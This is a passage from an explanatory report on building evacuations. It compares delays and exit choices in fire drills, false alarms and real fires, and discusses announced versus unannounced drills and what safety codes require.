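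Much of this delay came from people following instructions. The building's recorded voice alarm told people on the lowest floors to leave, and told everyone from the fifth floor up that they were in a safe place and should wait. Within five minutes somebody pulled a second alarm on the sixth floor, and the system then told people on floors 5 to 7 to go down three floors and again told those on the eighth floor and above to wait. About fifteen minutes later a live announcement told everybody to leave, but the recording telling people to stay played again on the upper floors. At least a third of the occupants got further instructions from a manager or warden, and some managers sent their staff out regardless of the announcements.

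Below the eighth floor, most people reported leaving within five minutes and nobody reported more than twenty. Kuligowski and Hoskins measured the effect of the floor with a linear regression, an equation like the one for delays at the World Trade Center, here in minutes:

delay = 3.75 + 7.31(eighth floor or above) + 1.56(waiting) + 1.16(helping) + 0.59(preparing) + 0.24(seeking information) − 1.41(training) + smaller terms

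The floor and training terms are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The other main terms count actions of each kind, and the smaller terms cover age, sex, disability and perceived risk. The equation predicts a delay of 5.1 minutes on a lower floor and 12.4 minutes on an upper floor for a trained man under 36 who had no disability, perceived no risk, waited once and made two preparations, such as fetching a coat and saving a file. The model explains only 29% of the variation between people, so its predictions for individuals are imprecise. The extra seven minutes on the upper floors is its clearest result, and the message is the likely cause.

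The same figures imply that occupants of lower floors delayed about 5.7 minutes on average, close to the 5.4 minutes in the Australian office fire and still at least double the delay in any office drill in the database. So some gap between fires and drills remains even where the alarm was an instruction to leave.

The fire also showed how the time of day affects who is in an office to help. Some wardens and managers had already gone home, as had some of the "buddies" whom the emergency plan assigned to help colleagues with disabilities. Most of them would have been at their desks for a drill at eleven in the morning. About a fifth of the occupants reported a condition that made leaving harder. Those who looked for information took about two minutes longer each time than other people did.

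People with fire training left 1.4 minutes sooner, other things being equal. The standard error is 0.74 minutes, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.9 minutes sooner to no difference. "Training" includes pamphlets, videos and seminars as well as drills, and 62% of the occupants had not taken part in a drill in the previous year. The result is therefore weak evidence that training in general helps, and very little can be concluded from it about drills.

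### Cameras, memories and the start of the clock

The fire times in the table are based largely on memory. Brennan reconstructed the Australian times from occupants' accounts and the few precise times available, and the figure for the larger hotel fire, at the MGM Grand near Las Vegas, comes from questionnaires. Lovreglio and colleagues had to combine filmed times with remembered ones, and their curve-fitting method could not account for the difference in accuracy.

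Besides remembering the delay, people must agree on when it began. On the upper floors of the 32-storey building, some respondents counted from the first message, which told them to stay, and others from the live order to leave. Someone who waited 15 minutes for the order and left two minutes after it could honestly report a delay of either 17 minutes or 2. Kuligowski and Hoskins removed the people who had evidently counted from the order. Including them would have lowered the mean even though nobody had behaved differently.

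In a fire without an alarm, people's delays have no common starting point. One hotel guest may smell smoke an hour before another wakes up. If the researcher measures delay from the first sign of fire in the building, rather than from when each guest noticed something, the second guest's delay includes that hour of sleep. An engineer who adds this delay to a separate allowance for detection and warning counts some of the same minutes twice.

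Questionnaires answered in whole minutes are also too coarse to measure quick responses. The shortest delay anyone reported in the 32-storey building was one minute, but three of the ten office drills had mean delays of less than a minute. Rounding could explain part of the gap between 5.7 minutes and the drills, but it is far too small to explain the gap between a two-minute delay in a hotel drill and a 74-minute delay in a hotel fire.

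Even the mean delay at the MGM Grand needs careful interpretation, because the standard deviation was 73 minutes, almost the same as the mean. The average combines people who left early with people who stayed for hours. A guest who opens the door on a corridor full of smoke may do better to shut it again and wait for rescue. A long delay can therefore be sensible or forced, and the mean doesn't distinguish such delays from indecision.

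### Which fires researchers study

A fire gets into the database only if somebody investigated it, published the results and recorded the spread of delays in some detail. Investigators have good reasons to choose disasters, such as the MGM Grand fire, which killed more than 80 people, and the North York fire, which killed six. They are rarely interested in a fire where the alarm rings and everybody walks out in two minutes. Failed alarms make deaths more likely, and fatal fires are more likely to be studied, so fires with failed alarms and long delays are probably far more common in the research than among fires in general.

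Xiong, Bruck and Ball argue in *Human Response to Non-Injury Accidental House Fires* that neither fatal fires nor evacuation exercises reveal much about how people respond to an ordinary fire at home. They worked instead from the daily records of two Australian fire services and interviewed 182 people who had come through house fires without serious injury. Evidence about people close to the flames is even scarcer. Brennan (1998) reports in *Response of Occupants Close to Fire* that, at the beginning of 1997, a database of responses to fires contained only three cases involving occupants of the apartment where the fire began.

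In the Portuguese survey *Comparison Between the Human Reactions in a Simulacrum and in a Real*, Cordeiro, Coelho and Nepomuceno questioned 22 people who had been in an industrial fire and 141 who had taken part in a drill at two shopping centres ("simulacrum" is their word for a drill). They also questioned a few people from two residential fires, and asked more than 600 members of the public what they would do in a fire.

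| | Industrial fire | Shopping-centre drill |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to leave within 3 minutes | 78% | 64% |
| Took longer than 3 minutes | 11% | 26% |
| Could not say how long they took | 11% | 10% |
| Took the alarm for a real fire | 89% | 9% |
| Thought the situation not dangerous | 5% | 42% |
| Took something with them | 32% | 62% |
| Left because someone told them to | 72% | 72% |

In this survey, the people in the fire were, if anything, quicker than those in the drill. Only 18 of them answered the question about time, so the 11% who took longer than three minutes were two people. The fire was also at an industrial site, and most of those who answered a question about smoke had encountered it on the way out. The shoppers and shop staff in the drill had less reason to hurry, and 84% of them knew about it. The survey is evidence that fires don't always produce longer delays than drills,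 but it can't establish that they produce shorter ones.

It also shows that people can behave differently even when their delay times are similar. In both events, people most often reported a delay of one to three minutes. In the drill, those who did something before leaving mostly packed up their things, while the most common task in the industrial fire was warning others. A safety manager who saw only the times might wrongly conclude that the drill had reproduced the fire.

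Of the members of the public who answered, 78% said they would not leave a building merely because someone told them to. But in the industrial fire and in the drill, 72% said they had left for that reason. The drill was a much better guide to the fire on this point than people's own predictions.

### Four years of Canadian office records

Researchers can also avoid relying too heavily on famous disasters by using routine records from ordinary buildings. *Where Drills Differ from Evacuations* (Kinateder, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared 93 drills with 23 unplanned evacuations, whether caused by fires or false alarms, in Canadian office buildings over four years. The two kinds of event differed in how often and when they happened, and in how long people reportedly took to get out. Drills outnumbered unplanned evacuations by about four to one, so most of what these buildings recorded about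 evacuation came from planned events.

The difference in reported times is hard to interpret because these are total evacuation times, which combine delay with travel. Kinateder and colleagues also found that total time correlated with the reported number of occupants. If a manager holds drills when the building is full, while unplanned alarms also come at lunchtime or in the evening, the two sets of times would differ even if everyone behaved the same way in both.

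Data from drills and unplanned evacuations are also often incomplete and unreliable, according to Kinateder and colleagues. In a drill, someone has normally agreed beforehand to time the evacuation and count people. In an unplanned evacuation, the same person may be searching a floor or talking to firefighters, and may write down a rough time afterwards. A manager therefore could not safely predict the time of a real evacuation by multiplying drill times by a ratio taken from such records.

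### From delay to the margin of safety

A simple calculation shows why an uncertain delay is so troublesome for engineers. Imagine a building where occupants need 8 minutes to travel to safety, and where conditions become intolerable 15 minutes after the alarm. All these values are invented. Because both times run from the alarm, the detection and warning terms drop out:

margin = 15 − (delay + 8)

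With a delay of 1.2 minutes, typical of an office drill, people are out after 9.2 minutes, and the design passes with a margin of 5.8 minutes. With a delay of 10.7 minutes, as in the Australian apartment fire, they need 18.7 minutes, and the design fails by 3.7 minutes even though the stairs, doors and fire are the same. The design fails if the delay exceeds 7 minutes, which is between the delays in the ordinary apartment drills and those in the drills with poor alarms.

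An error in travel time matters much less. If people walked a quarter more slowly than the engineer assumed, travel would take about 10.7 minutes instead of 8, and with the short delay the building would still pass. Whiting (2005), in *A Review of International Research Efforts Related to Occupant Pre-movement Behaviour*, cites an analysis by Crawford that tested which inputs decide whether a simulated evacuation succeeds. Walking speed was insignificant compared with the response time, the time to detect the fire and the time until conditions become untenable. Whiting considers the response time the hardest input to quantify, and says it is debatable whether data from unannounced trial evacuations are suitable.

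The mean delay is the wrong figure to put into the formula, because the required time is the time by which everyone is safe. Suppose that 95 of 100 people leave after 1 minute and the other five after 11. The mean delay is 1.5 minutes, which suggests a margin of 5.5 minutes, but the last five reach safety 19 minutes after the alarm, four minutes too late. Halving the delay of the 95 would lower the mean without saving anyone. The five may travel faster than the rest on empty stairs, but they would have to halve their travel time to survive.

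Real delays have this lopsided shape, with most people leaving early and a few leaving very late. Lovreglio and colleagues therefore fitted curves to their data instead of relying on means. One of these, the Weibull distribution, gives the share of people who have still not set off after t minutes:

share still waiting = exp(−(t/a)^b)

For the main group of office events, a is 2.321 minutes and b is 1.195, so the share of occupants whose delay would exceed the 7-minute limit is exp(−3.74), or 2.4%. In a building with 1,000 occupants, that is 24 people, even though the mean delay is only about 2.2 minutes. For the slow group of apartment events, where a is 12.077 minutes and b is 0.978, more than half of occupants would exceed the limit.

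The office estimate is shaky for the slowest few per cent of people, which is where it matters. They are few in number, and the curve fits the office data only moderately well, with an R² of 0.57 (1 would be a perfect fit). The office data include only one fire, which contributed 106 of the 1,500 people but probably a large share of the slowest, since its mean delay was about twice that of the slowest drill. A curve fitted to the drills alone would probably show fewer people leaving late.

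Drills are poor at identifying these people who leave late. Organizers may excuse people who need help on the stairs, and someone who never heard the bell may not appear in the record. A manager can then get a short evacuation time because the slowest people weren't counted.

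## Two drills and two false alarms in an Auckland library

The fires and drills compared so far happened in different buildings, with different alarms and at different hours. Even drills in similar buildings give different results. *Investigating a university library building evacuation in Pakistan* (2022) reports that 85 students in one drill took a mean of 24.3 seconds to start leaving, which was shorter than the times published for similar buildings elsewhere. To isolate the effect of a drill, a researcher would keep the building, the alarm and the staff procedure the same, and change only whether somebody had planned the event.

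In 2019, the Massey University library in Auckland, New Zealand, had two unannounced drills and two false alarms. *Exploring occupant exit choices during fire drills and false alarm evacuations* (Tong, Bode and colleagues, 2025) used security footage of all four events to study which exits people chose. Lovreglio and Kuligowski used the same events for a 2022 study of pre-evacuation time. Exit choice matters because if most people head for one staircase, a queue forms there while other stairs stand nearly empty.

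### The four evacuations

The library has five floors, one of them partly underground. In every event the same recorded voice told people to leave immediately by the nearest exit, and a member of staff went round telling people to go, starting on the ground and first floors. Fire curtains also dropped from the ceiling and closed the stairs between the ground floor and the floors directly above and below it.

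| Event | Date and time in 2019 | Floors open | Exit choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Saturday 2 March, 1:19 p.m. | 2 | 44 |
| Drill | Wednesday 6 March, 10:08 a.m. | 5 | 119 |
| Drill | 11 September, 9:52 a.m. | 5 | 126 |
| False alarm | Thursday 31 October, 7:59 p.m. | 5 | 208 |

The library's 33 cameras covered most of the public areas. The researchers used the recordings to identify which exits 497 people chose, 245 in the drills and 252 in the false alarms. They left out the staff who were managing the evacuation.

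For each evacuee, the researchers estimated the straight-line distance to every available exit on the floor. They also counted how many others had already chosen each exit when that person began to move, and noted whether a staff member was directing people to it. They treated an exit as familiar if people commonly used it on ordinary days. Nobody asked the evacuees which exits they knew, so each exit got the same familiarity value for a daily user of the library as for a first-time visitor.

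### From exits to probabilities

Tong and colleagues analysed the choices with a multinomial logit model, a standard method for studying how people choose among several options. The model gives each exit a score, V, which rises with features that attract people and falls with features that put them off. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of choosing exit A = exp(V of A) / sum of exp(V) over all exits on the floor

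Only differences between scores matter. If two exits have equal scores, each has a probability of 50%. If one is ahead by 1 point, its probability is 73%, and if it is ahead by 2 points, 88%. The coefficients that best fitted the 497 choices were:

V = −2.36(distance) + 5.21(crowd) + 0.91(staff direction) + 0.88(familiar) − 1.70(drill × crowd) − 34.38(drill × familiar) − 2.60(familiar × crowd) + 34.52(familiar × ground floor)

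The variable "Drill" is 1 in a drill and 0 in a false alarm, so the terms that contain it measure how drills differed from false alarms. Distance and crowd are shares of the total across all exits, not metres or numbers of people. If six of the ten people who have already chosen an exit took exit A, its crowd value is 0.6.

Suppose that there are two exits at equal distances, neither of them familiar, and no staff member is directing people to either. Six people have taken exit A and four have taken exit B. In a false alarm, A's score is ahead by 5.21 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.04, which gives the next person a 74% chance of choosing A. In a drill the crowd coefficient is 5.21 − 1.70 = 3.51, the lead is 0.70 and the chance is 67%. The same calculation for other splits gives these results:

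| Earlier evacuees who took exit A | Chance of A in a false alarm | Chance of A in a drill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 74% | 67% |
| 70% | 89% | 80% |
| 80% | 96% | 89% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% |

People tended to follow others in both the drills and the false alarms, but less strongly in the drills. This difference can change which exit most people take. If exit A in the 60% case were twice as far away as B, the next person would have a 56% chance of choosing A in a false alarm, but only 48% in a drill. A safety manager watching the drill would see slightly more than half of people follow the instruction to use the nearest exit, and might not expect most people to ignore it in an unplanned alarm.

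Tong and colleagues also fitted a simpler model without the interaction terms. They write that people avoided busy exits in this model, but their results table gives a crowd coefficient of +2.95, which means people preferred busy exits. The coefficient agrees with the fuller model, so their written statement is probably a mistake.

### How large the difference is

The drop of 1.70 in the crowd coefficient has a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.6, inferred from its test statistic. Such a drop would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 497 choices were independent, but they were not, because people in the same evacuation watched each other and heard the same staff.

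Tong and colleagues also calculated a standardized effect size, Cohen's d, by comparing the model's predictions with and without each term. It was 0.409 for the effect of the crowd and 0.021 for the difference in that effect between drills and false alarms. By convention, even 0.2 counts as small. The last row of the table suggests one reason the second figure is so low. When nearly everybody has already taken the same exit, the next person will probably follow in either kind of event.

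The crowd coefficient may also reflect behaviour other than following. Two friends who leave together by the same door add to it, as do strangers who independently choose the most visible door, because the model has no term for groups or exit visibility. If more people were studying with friends on a Thursday evening than on a weekday morning, the coefficient would be higher in the evening even if strangers influenced one another no more than in the morning.

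### The familiarity result

Tong and colleagues report that familiar exits, too, attracted people less in drills than in false alarms. The direction may be right, but the size of the coefficients is not believable. For two exits that are alike except that one is familiar, and with nobody yet at either, the model gives these chances of choosing the familiar one:

| | False alarm | Drill |
|---|---|---|
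| Ground floor | almost exactly 100% | 74% |
| Other floors | 71% | about 3 in a quadrillion |

A sample of 497 choices cannot establish a probability as small as 3 in a quadrillion. Tong and colleagues do not discuss the size of these figures, but the most likely cause is sparse data. If nobody on certain floors chose a familiar exit during the drills, the model fits slightly better each time the coefficient grows in size, so the software keeps increasing its size until a stopping rule ends the process. If none of 30 people use an exit, that is good evidence that fewer than about one in ten would, but not that the probability is practically zero.

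The curtains may have contributed to this, because they closed some everyday stairs and could have left people on some floors with few familiar exits. The general preference for familiar exits also depends on which model is used. In the simpler model, people appeared to avoid familiar exits, with a coefficient of −0.95, and the sign changed only when the researchers added the interactions. The result for crowds is more reliable because its coefficients are of ordinary size, although they come from the same model.

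### Two events of each kind

The drill term in the model covers every difference between the two drills and the two false alarms. Both drills were held at about ten on a weekday morning. One false alarm came on a Saturday, with three floors closed, and the other at eight in the evening. The people in the library at those times may have differed in age, how well they knew the building and whether they had come alone.

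The evening of 31 October accounted for 208 of the 252 choices made in false alarms (83%), so the study largely compares two mornings with one evening. That evening also had the most people in view. Kinateder and Warren found, in virtual-reality experiments that Tong and colleagues cite, that exit choice depends on the size of a crowd as well as its share of the total. Seventy people out of a hundred may attract the next person more than seven out of ten, but the model treats the two cases as the same. A fuller library could therefore have raised the crowd coefficient that evening even if drills had no effect.

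If the attraction of crowds varied from one evacuation to the next for reasons unrelated to whether it was planned, the two drills would still have the two lowest values one time in six, because there are six ways to pick two events out of four. Tong and colleagues pooled the events of each kind, so their results don't show whether the two drills resembled each other or whether the Saturday false alarm resembled the Thursday one.

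The researchers tested how well the model predicts choices it was not fitted to. They split the data at random into five parts, fitted the model to four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this for each part. On average the model was right 85% of the time. But each part contained people from the same four evacuations, so the test doesn't show how well the model would predict a new evacuation. A stricter test would fit the model to three of the evacuations and predict the fourth.

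### How people could tell that it was a drill

In both the drills and the false alarms, people heard the same voice and saw no fire. Anyone in a drill who did not suspect it was one had no reason to behave differently from someone in a false alarm. Unless the difference in exit choice was due to chance, the time of day or the people present, some people in the drills must have known or suspected that they were in a drill.

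Only the library manager knew the date, but they had several ways of finding out. The library holds one or two drills a year, usually during the first and second semesters. These often follow drills in other campus buildings. Shortly before each drill, facilities staff in high-visibility jackets walk in to set off a smoke detector on the ground floor. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this can tip off both library staff and students. This is a leak, meaning a sign from which participants can work out that an event is a drill or a test.

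The jackets could affect even people who never saw them, because a librarian who recognizes the facilities team may give instructions more calmly, and students may take their cue from the librarian. The staff followed the same procedure in all four events, but the study did not measure how urgently they spoke.

Tong and colleagues suggest that people may prefer crowded exits in unplanned evacuations because they are less prepared and feel more urgency. This is plausible, since someone who is unsure what is going on can learn from where others are heading, while someone who has guessed it is a drill can take the nearest door. But the researchers had no interviews or questionnaires, so they could not compare people who had guessed it was a drill with people who had not.

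The footage might still offer a partial test. The facilities staff entered on the ground floor, where more people would have seen them than on the third floor. If the jackets mattered, the difference between drills and false alarms should be larger on the ground floor, at least until word spread upstairs. The published model has no term that would show this for crowds. In future drills, the library could send the staff in ordinary clothes or have them arrive hours early.

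### Why a false alarm is the better test

Word of a false alarm can't leak, because nobody knows it is coming. The wardens may be at lunch, and the manager can't pick a convenient hour. People inside also can't rule out a fire. In the first minutes, a person on the third floor has to decide what the alarm means, and is in much the same position whether a faulty detector or a fire in the basement set it off.

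Organizations still rarely learn much from false alarms. In *Myth 16* (2015), the Fire Industry Association (FIA), a British trade body, advises employers not to count a false alarm as one of their regular drills. The FIA accepts that a false alarm may reinforce staff training, but points out that nobody has arranged to monitor behaviour or time the evacuation. This objection is weaker where cameras are always recording, as they were in the Auckland library.

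Wireless networks can also provide a record of evacuations. In *Evaluating Emergency Evacuation Events Using Building WiFi Data*, Pasquel Mohottige, Habibi Gharakheili and colleagues analysed 180 days of connection logs from 14 buildings on a Sydney university campus. They counted the devices connected in each building every minute and looked for a sudden fall followed by a steep rise, as people left and came back. They filtered the counts to keep only movements lasting 15 to 45 minutes, which helped separate evacuations from class changes and the end of the working day. They used 14 planned drills to set the detection threshold.

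The method found 29 unplanned evacuations. In the four buildings where the researchers could check it against official records, it found 16. Ten of these were missing from the records, and one was recorded under the wrong date. Some of the ten may not have been evacuations, since the only evidence for them is the shape of a curve. The method also missed a recorded evacuation of an office building at 5:05 p.m., apparently because the staff went home instead of returning to their desks.

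The same records show that drills poorly match the hours when alarms go off. Of the 14 unplanned evacuations listed for those four buildings, seven happened between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., when few people were inside. The drills there took place between about 10 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. Wi-Fi logs can't show why people hesitated or whom they followed, and their one-minute resolution is too coarse to measure short delays. But a safety manager could use them to find out how often a building empties unexpectedly and roughly how long it takes.

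In Finland, Rinne and colleagues filmed drills at two schools and obtained surveillance footage of an unplanned fire alarm at a third. In the unplanned evacuation, pupils took between 6 and 76 seconds to start moving, and some first looked for friends or more information. In one drill, the headmistress gave the order over loudspeakers, and the curve fitted to the pupils' times puts 95% of them between about 15 and 26 seconds.

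Even so, 95% of people were out within 2.4 minutes in the unplanned evacuation, compared with 2.2 and 3.4 minutes in the drills. The last person did not leave until 3.8 minutes, mostly because staff spent longer checking that nobody remained inside. The schools had pupils of different ages and used different alarms, so this is weaker evidence than the Auckland comparison, but it suggests that a drill can give a realistic total time without reproducing the pupils' uncertainty or the staff's thoroughness.

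A false alarm still involves no fire, so there is no smoke to confirm the warning, and people who doubt it may keep doubting it all the way to the assembly point. Earlier false alarms can add to their doubt. *Smoke forces faculty students out of library*, an article in the University of Louisiana Monroe's student newspaper, ULM Hawkeye, describes an evacuation that shows how a second cue can change people's minds. The library had had several false alarms in the previous year. One student was walking downstairs, believing this was another, when the smell of smoke reached the stairs and a security guard shouted that it was not a drill.

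Smoke can also change where people go. In a virtual-reality experiment that Tong and colleagues cite, smoke, distance, familiarity and the behaviour of others all affected which exit people chose. In Auckland, there was no smoke at the exits the fire curtains had left open, and people who followed the crowd to a more distant one lost a little time at most. The footage can't show how quickly they would have stopped following if the people ahead had been walking towards smoke.

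## Announced and unannounced drills

The students in the Auckland library received no notice of its drills, although some may have guessed. Researchers have mostly studied drills of this kind. All but ten of the drills in the pre-evacuation database are labelled "unannounced", meaning that nobody told the participants anything beforehand. In the other ten, participants knew the time (an announced drill) or knew only roughly when to expect the alarm (a semi-announced drill). Researchers prefer unannounced drills because they want to see people work out for themselves what an alarm means. But surprise interrupts work and can injure or frighten people, so an unannounced drill is worth running only if it reveals something an announced one would miss.

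### An unannounced drill at CERN

*Investigating office buildings evacuations using unannounced fire drills* (Rahouti, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2021) describes a drill in two neighbouring office buildings at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The alarm went off at about half past ten on a rainy June morning, and the occupants did not know a drill was due. The researchers filmed 203 of them and measured pre-evacuation times for 142.

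The mean delay was 29.3 seconds in one building and 34.8 seconds in the other. After 65 seconds, about 5% of people had not set off, compared with about two-thirds according to the curve fitted to the main group of office events in the database. The true delays at CERN were probably shorter than the measured ones, because the cameras were in corridors and on stairs. For people who started from their desks, the recorded delay includes the walk into camera view.

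The delays at CERN are among the shortest recorded in this type of building. Rahouti and colleagues describe them as the shortest, but their own table of earlier studies includes a British drill with a mean delay of 28 seconds, based on only 19 people.

They credit the speed to CERN's training, which includes online courses and regular drills, and to its emergency guides. Five guides in each building, wearing yellow or orange vests, urged people to leave and directed them to the exits. Both explanations are plausible, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The drill shows that the organization can respond quickly when its guides are at work, but not that people would have responded to the alarm alone.

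People left quickly but not in a rush. More than half carried something, such as a bag or laptop. The mean speed down the stairs was 0.88 metres a second, faster than in most earlier studies. Rahouti and colleagues suggest that training, surprise and uncrowded stairs may have contributed. The uncrowded stairs are probably the main reason, since there was never more than one person per square metre, too few to slow anyone down.

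### Do people leave sooner without notice?

The ten office drills in the database suggest that delays are longer in announced drills than in unannounced ones, contrary to what we would expect if notice made people quicker. The averages below weight each drill by the number of people timed.

| Notice | Drills | People timed | Mean delay in each drill (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
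| Unannounced | 6 | 1,148 | 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Partly unannounced | 2 | 204 | 1.2, 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Announced | 2 | 42 | 2.0, 2.7 | 2.6 |

This may be because someone who knows that an alarm is harmless can finish an email before leaving, while someone who is unsure may prefer to get out. But the announced row covers only 42 people in two buildings, both in Finland. The other eight office drills took place elsewhere, so any effect of notice is mixed up with differences between countries, buildings and alarms. The labels "announced" and "unannounced" are also not fully reliable, as Proulx's Canadian apartment drills showed.

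Other drills with notice had short delays. Rinne and colleagues filmed drills in three Helsinki office buildings where staff knew the exact day and time. Four women filmed leaving their offices did so after 19, 22, 23 and 28 seconds. The Pakistani library drill, which had a mean delay of 24.3 seconds, was semi-announced. Short delays therefore occur with full notice, partial notice and none.

A short delay does not necessarily mean that people feel urgency. *Investigating a university library building evacuation in Pakistan* reports that the students walked at only 0.74 metres a second on level floors, slower than in earlier studies. The office workers at CERN averaged 1.17 and 1.28 metres a second in the corridors of their two buildings.

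A direct test would compare announced and unannounced drills in the same building. None of the ten office drills can be paired this way, because no two took place in buildings with the same country and number of floors, and CERN's buildings had only one drill each. An organization with twenty similar offices could run the experiment at little extra cost. Each office would hold one announced and one unannounced drill, at the same hour and with the same alarm. Half would start with the announced drill and half with the unannounced one, because people learn from whichever comes first. Comparing each office with itself would remove most of the differences between buildings that confound the comparisons in the table. At CERN, the mean delays in the two buildings differed by 5.5 seconds, more than chance would readily explain, even though both drills were unannounced and took place on the same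 morning.

### Drills and real alarms in Finland

In the Finnish collection of 12 drills and 4 real fire alarms, people usually knew in advance when a drill would take place, and Rinne and colleagues think this explains some of the short delays before leaving. Most people in the drills left on very little information, but in the real alarms most did not start to leave until they had received two signals. At a bus terminal, travellers who could see smoke through a glass partition still stayed until a second signal or an announcement.

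Staff tended to work independently in drills, since they already knew what was happening and what to do. In real alarms, they more often moved in groups and went to look for the cause. A manager who has watched only announced drills may therefore overestimate how many floors a small team can clear.

One shopping centre had both a drill and a real alarm within a few months. It held the drill at dawn, before opening, with about 100 staff, roughly a tenth of the usual number. They had practised finding the exits and were out in four minutes. In the real alarm, a faulty sprinkler in a supermarket set off a message that staff were investigating. About 13 minutes passed before the fire brigade arrived and ordered the supermarket evacuated. Security guards then had to tell customers one at a time to leave. Some customers put more goods in their trolleys on the way to the tills, where the trolleys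 caused a jam, and about 30 new shoppers walked in during the evacuation.

An unannounced staff drill at dawn would have revealed none of this, because there were no customers in the building. When a drill takes place and who is present can matter as much as whether it was announced.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of advance notice. Three of the four real alarms were in shops or the bus terminal, where people were busy with their own errands, while many of the drills were in schools and offices. When Rinne and colleagues were able to compare how long individual classrooms took to empty, they found no remarkable difference between a real alarm and the drills.

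Only one of the 12 drills was even partly unannounced. It took place at a factory with about 80 staff, where the safety team knew the day and time. Organizers simulated an explosion in a warehouse, but the alarm buttons failed. One woman saw smoke in a corridor and shouted that there was a fire. Another asked whether there really was one and had to be convinced before they both walked out. A man then opened office doors along the corridor and told people to go. Workers in three offices came out 11, 16 and 40 seconds after he spoke to them. Most staff received the text message about the fire only after they had left.

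An announced drill would also have exposed the broken buttons and the slow text messages. It would have been less likely to show that people could spread a warning by word of mouth or would question it. Although this drill was unannounced, about ten people who came along the corridor knew it was a drill, and some of them stopped at their offices for coats or other belongings.

Advance notice can also slow people down. Before a drill in a Finnish cinema, the audience learned in detail what would happen and how the alarm would be given. When the alarm took a different form, some people did not respond to the bell and waited for staff to tell them what to do. They were acting on what they had been told to expect, and they would not have had that briefing before a real fire.

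### What each kind of drill can measure

An announced drill is useful for testing whether people know the routes and can carry out the procedure, and whether the equipment works. Although staff in one of the Helsinki offices knew the exact time of the drill and had studied the exits, most were still in the corridor a minute after the alarm, considering which way to go. Then three people chose a route, and about ten followed.

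In a drill at a Finnish church, the congregation knew that the alarm would come during the service. Four people in wheelchairs took part. One wheelchair was powered and too wide for the exit ramp, so four men had to help it down. The same problem would have occurred in a fire that nobody expected, and the church could now buy a wider ramp.

Failures in announced drills are informative because people have had a chance to prepare. If staff who have studied the exits still can't choose one, they are unlikely to do better when surprised. A prompt evacuation is harder to interpret because it shows only that people can follow the procedure when they know what the alarm means.

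An unannounced drill can test whether people recognize the alarm and decide to act on it. In *A study of staff pre-evacuation behaviors in a Malaysian hotel*, Noumeur, Lovreglio and colleagues held one for the staff of an 11-storey hotel tower. Most of the staff began by investigating the alarm or ignoring it, and they took longer to leave than the others. An announced drill would probably have hidden this, since few people investigate an alarm they have been told to expect. Staff delays matter because hotel guests look to staff for guidance.

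Staff who had taken part in earlier drills or were more aware of fire safety left sooner. Fire training, experience of a fire and familiarity with the alarm made no difference. These are associations within one group of employees, and conscientious people may both attend more drills and respond faster.

The hotel and CERN drills were both unannounced, but people hesitated in one and responded very quickly in the other, so surprise has no fixed effect on delay. Without advance notice, how quickly people respond depends more on their habits, their training and the people nearby.

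Organizers can also announce some details of a drill and withhold others. In a Finnish hospital drill, nurses knew the day but not the hour or which room would be "on fire". They found the room 26 seconds after the alarm sounded in their ward and moved all six patients out within about two minutes of the alarm. The drill was a fair test of their search, but a less convincing test of the night shift it was meant to represent. Only three nurses were on the ward, as there would have been at night, but twelve more arrived from the neighbouring ward within about a minute.

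Occupational Health & Safety's *Fire Drills Evaluating Employee Exit Strategies* (2016) suggests an alternative for workplaces that can't hold unannounced drills. Organizers place traffic cones or cardboard flames in front of an exit, without physically blocking it, and watch how employees respond. Because employees don't expect the obstacle, the drill can test whether they know a second route. It can't show whether they would take an unexpected alarm seriously, since they know the alarm is coming.

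### What the rules require

Safety codes differ on how much warning participants should get before a drill. The 2015 edition of NFPA 101, a model safety code published by the US National Fire Protection Association, calls for drills "at expected and unexpected times," according to the 2017 review by Gwynne and colleagues. Under the code, organizers should also vary the conditions and put orderly movement ahead of speed. The British standard BS 9999 goes further, calling for drills at unpredictable times and without participants' prior knowledge.

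Mixing announced and unannounced drills lets an organization teach people and then test them. The British rule protects the test, but if an organization applies it to every drill, people get no chance to prepare for difficult tasks such as using an evacuation chair. Under BS 9999, organizers should also explain the drill's objective to staff, which they can do without revealing the date as long as they don't do it the day before.

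The fire service can be told about a drill that is kept secret from the occupants. New Zealand requires building owners to notify the fire service at least ten working days before a trial evacuation. In Italy, firefighters don't need to be alerted. Notifying them seems prudent where alarms summon a fire engine automatically, because a crew sent to a drill may reach a real fire late.

Health care drills can surprise the staff being tested without surprising patients. For new health care buildings, the 2015 edition of NFPA 101 requires drills every quarter on each shift but does not require staff to move infirm or bedridden patients. Between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., staff may use a coded announcement instead of the audible alarm, so a night nurse can face an unexpected drill while patients sleep. Such a drill does not show how long it would take to move real patients or how they would respond to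 the alarm.

Rules on notice also matter little if organizations don't hold the drills. In 2009 the Auditor General of Canada examined federal departments that were required to hold annual drills, and a third could not show that they had.

### The cost of surprise

Some drawbacks of drills are the same with or without notice. Work stops, people may fall on the stairs, and somebody has to organize the drill. Gwynne and colleagues point out that even fit people who could easily walk down from the third floor become vulnerable when they have to walk down from the 75th.

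Unannounced drills are more disruptive because people can't prepare. With a day's notice, a laboratory can postpone a delicate experiment, a call centre can divert its calls, and an employee with a bad knee can arrange to leave early or wear different shoes. Without notice, the experiment may be ruined, and the employee has to either take the stairs or awkwardly explain why they shouldn't. Organizers can protect such people by exempting them in advance, but this also tells them that a drill is coming.

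Drills at night or in winter carry further risks, and Gwynne and colleagues note that ethical concerns may rule them out. This may be one reason the database records no apartment drill in the early morning. Noumeur and colleagues cite unannounced hotel drills by Kobes and colleagues in which people took 28 to 878 seconds to leave. Those in the real hotel were asleep when the alarm sounded, and they took longer than participants in a virtual version.

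Research drills are harder to keep unannounced because researchers normally need consent, and asking people for permission to film an evacuation tells them to expect one. Rinne and colleagues, for example, obtained consent in advance from the people they filmed, or from the guardians of children.

Gwynne and colleagues argue that a drill is easier to justify when the participants benefit from it. By that standard, an unannounced office drill is more defensible if the staff later learn what went wrong and how to do better. If the drill only gives the safety manager an evacuation time, the staff have taken the risk for little benefit.

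### Drills for school shootings

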